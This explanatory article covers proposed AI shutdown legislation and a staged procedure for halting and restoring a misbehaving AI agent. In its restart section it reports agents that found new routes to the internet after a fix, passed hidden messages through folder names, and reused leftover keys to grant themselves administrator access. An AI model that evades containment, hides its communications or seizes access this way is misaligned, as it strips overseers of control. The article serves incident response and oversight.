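Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. Other proposals include the AI Emergency Button Act. Lieu's office says the AI Kill Switch Act would generally cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to stop a model's operations, cut off users' access, suspend risky accounts and shut the model down completely. Defying an emergency shutdown order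 could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

That maximum is about fifteen times the daily revenue of the smallest company the bill would cover. For a company earning $50 billion a year, it would be about 15% of a day's revenue, so the largest developers would have the least financial reason to obey.

Lieu's case for the bill is that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, and that powerful systems may resist human intervention. The go-around figure supports another argument for it, because a developer that loses money from every pause is likely to delay pausing. An outside authority doesn't lose that money, but it knows less about the system and may act on weak evidence. Anthropic made this complaint after the June 2026 withdrawal.

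Who may order a measure should depend largely on how quickly it must be taken. Control Room can cut off a job before any official in Washington could assess the alert, so the operator must have the authority to order the first measures. A government order makes more sense when the operator refuses to act, when several companies have to stop together, or when the measure would harm people who aren't the operator's customers.

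Congress had enacted no such arrangement when Perez published his survey in October. He notes that the executive order of June 2026 on advanced AI doesn't specify who may order a deployment halted, and that state laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure but give no one the power to interrupt a system. OpenAI has asked Congress for binding safety rules. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that Congress is due to adjourn in December, and any bill that hasn't passed when the current term ends in January will have to start again.

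Perez proposes a duty on companies to maintain working stops, emergency authority to order a stop at the level of data centres and other infrastructure, and access to the evidence for regulators and independent evaluators. That access would let officials examine the evidence themselves, which would address the strongest objection to government orders.

### Restarting the system

Staff need to start preparing for a restart while they are still stopping the agent, because some measures destroy evidence they will need. A short anonymous playbook from AI Investigations recommends the mildest measure that stops the harm. Its order of preference is revoking access at the outside services, then disconnecting the network, then suspending the agent's process, which freezes it with its memory intact. No test results support the playbook, but its technical reasoning is sound. The payment company can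 keep the halt as its first measure if the halt suspends the process rather than ending it. The company should still revoke the credentials soon afterwards, as with any paused agent.

Staff should save the memory, the logs, the agent's instructions and notes, and the exact versions of the model and harness. They should also get the bank's record of payments, which the agent could not have edited.

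Next they have to check more than whether the original fault was repaired. When OpenAI rebuilt its software store in July, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, so the known route seemed closed. The agents then found another route. They also rebuilt their message board by writing messages in folder names. OpenAI explains that these agents had been trained while the earlier message board and internet access existed. The model had probably kept habits it learned from the old version of the software.

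On July 19, agents using a different model found key material and code left over from the earlier break-in in the rebuilt system's cache, and used them to make themselves administrators again. The next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Before a restart, staff should therefore search for accounts, keys, scheduled tasks and files that the agent created, and replace every credential it could have read.

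OpenAI resumed its research more cautiously after that. It first restored a limited, more secure way for models to run code, then decided separately whether each workload could resume. Safety and alignment work moved to the new environments first. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model is trained by rewarding successful behaviour. According to The Insider, training resumed on October 1 after the September breach, with the models cut off from the internet.

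The payment company could likewise restore its agent in stages, using the kind of limited safe mode that Gruetzemacher recommends:

1. Bring back the monitor, the logs and every stop measure, and test them on a duplicate agent.
2. Correct the ledger against the bank's records and cancel anything the agent had scheduled.
3. Let the agent read invoices and propose payments without a bank credential.
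4. Give it a new credential with a low limit, and have a clerk approve each payment.
5. Restore its normal limits, and only then allow it to start helper agents.

The fourth stage needs a fixed length, or impatient staff will cut it short. If 59 supervised payments in a row show no fault, the company can be 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than one payment in twenty, provided the supervised payments resemble its normal work. To be equally confident that the fault affects fewer than one in a hundred, it needs 299 fault-free payments in a row.

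Someone also has to approve each stage. OpenAI's new incident protocol is meant to define who may pause or isolate a system and who may approve its restoration. At the payment company, the person who approves restoration should be someone other than the manager whose backlog of invoices is growing.
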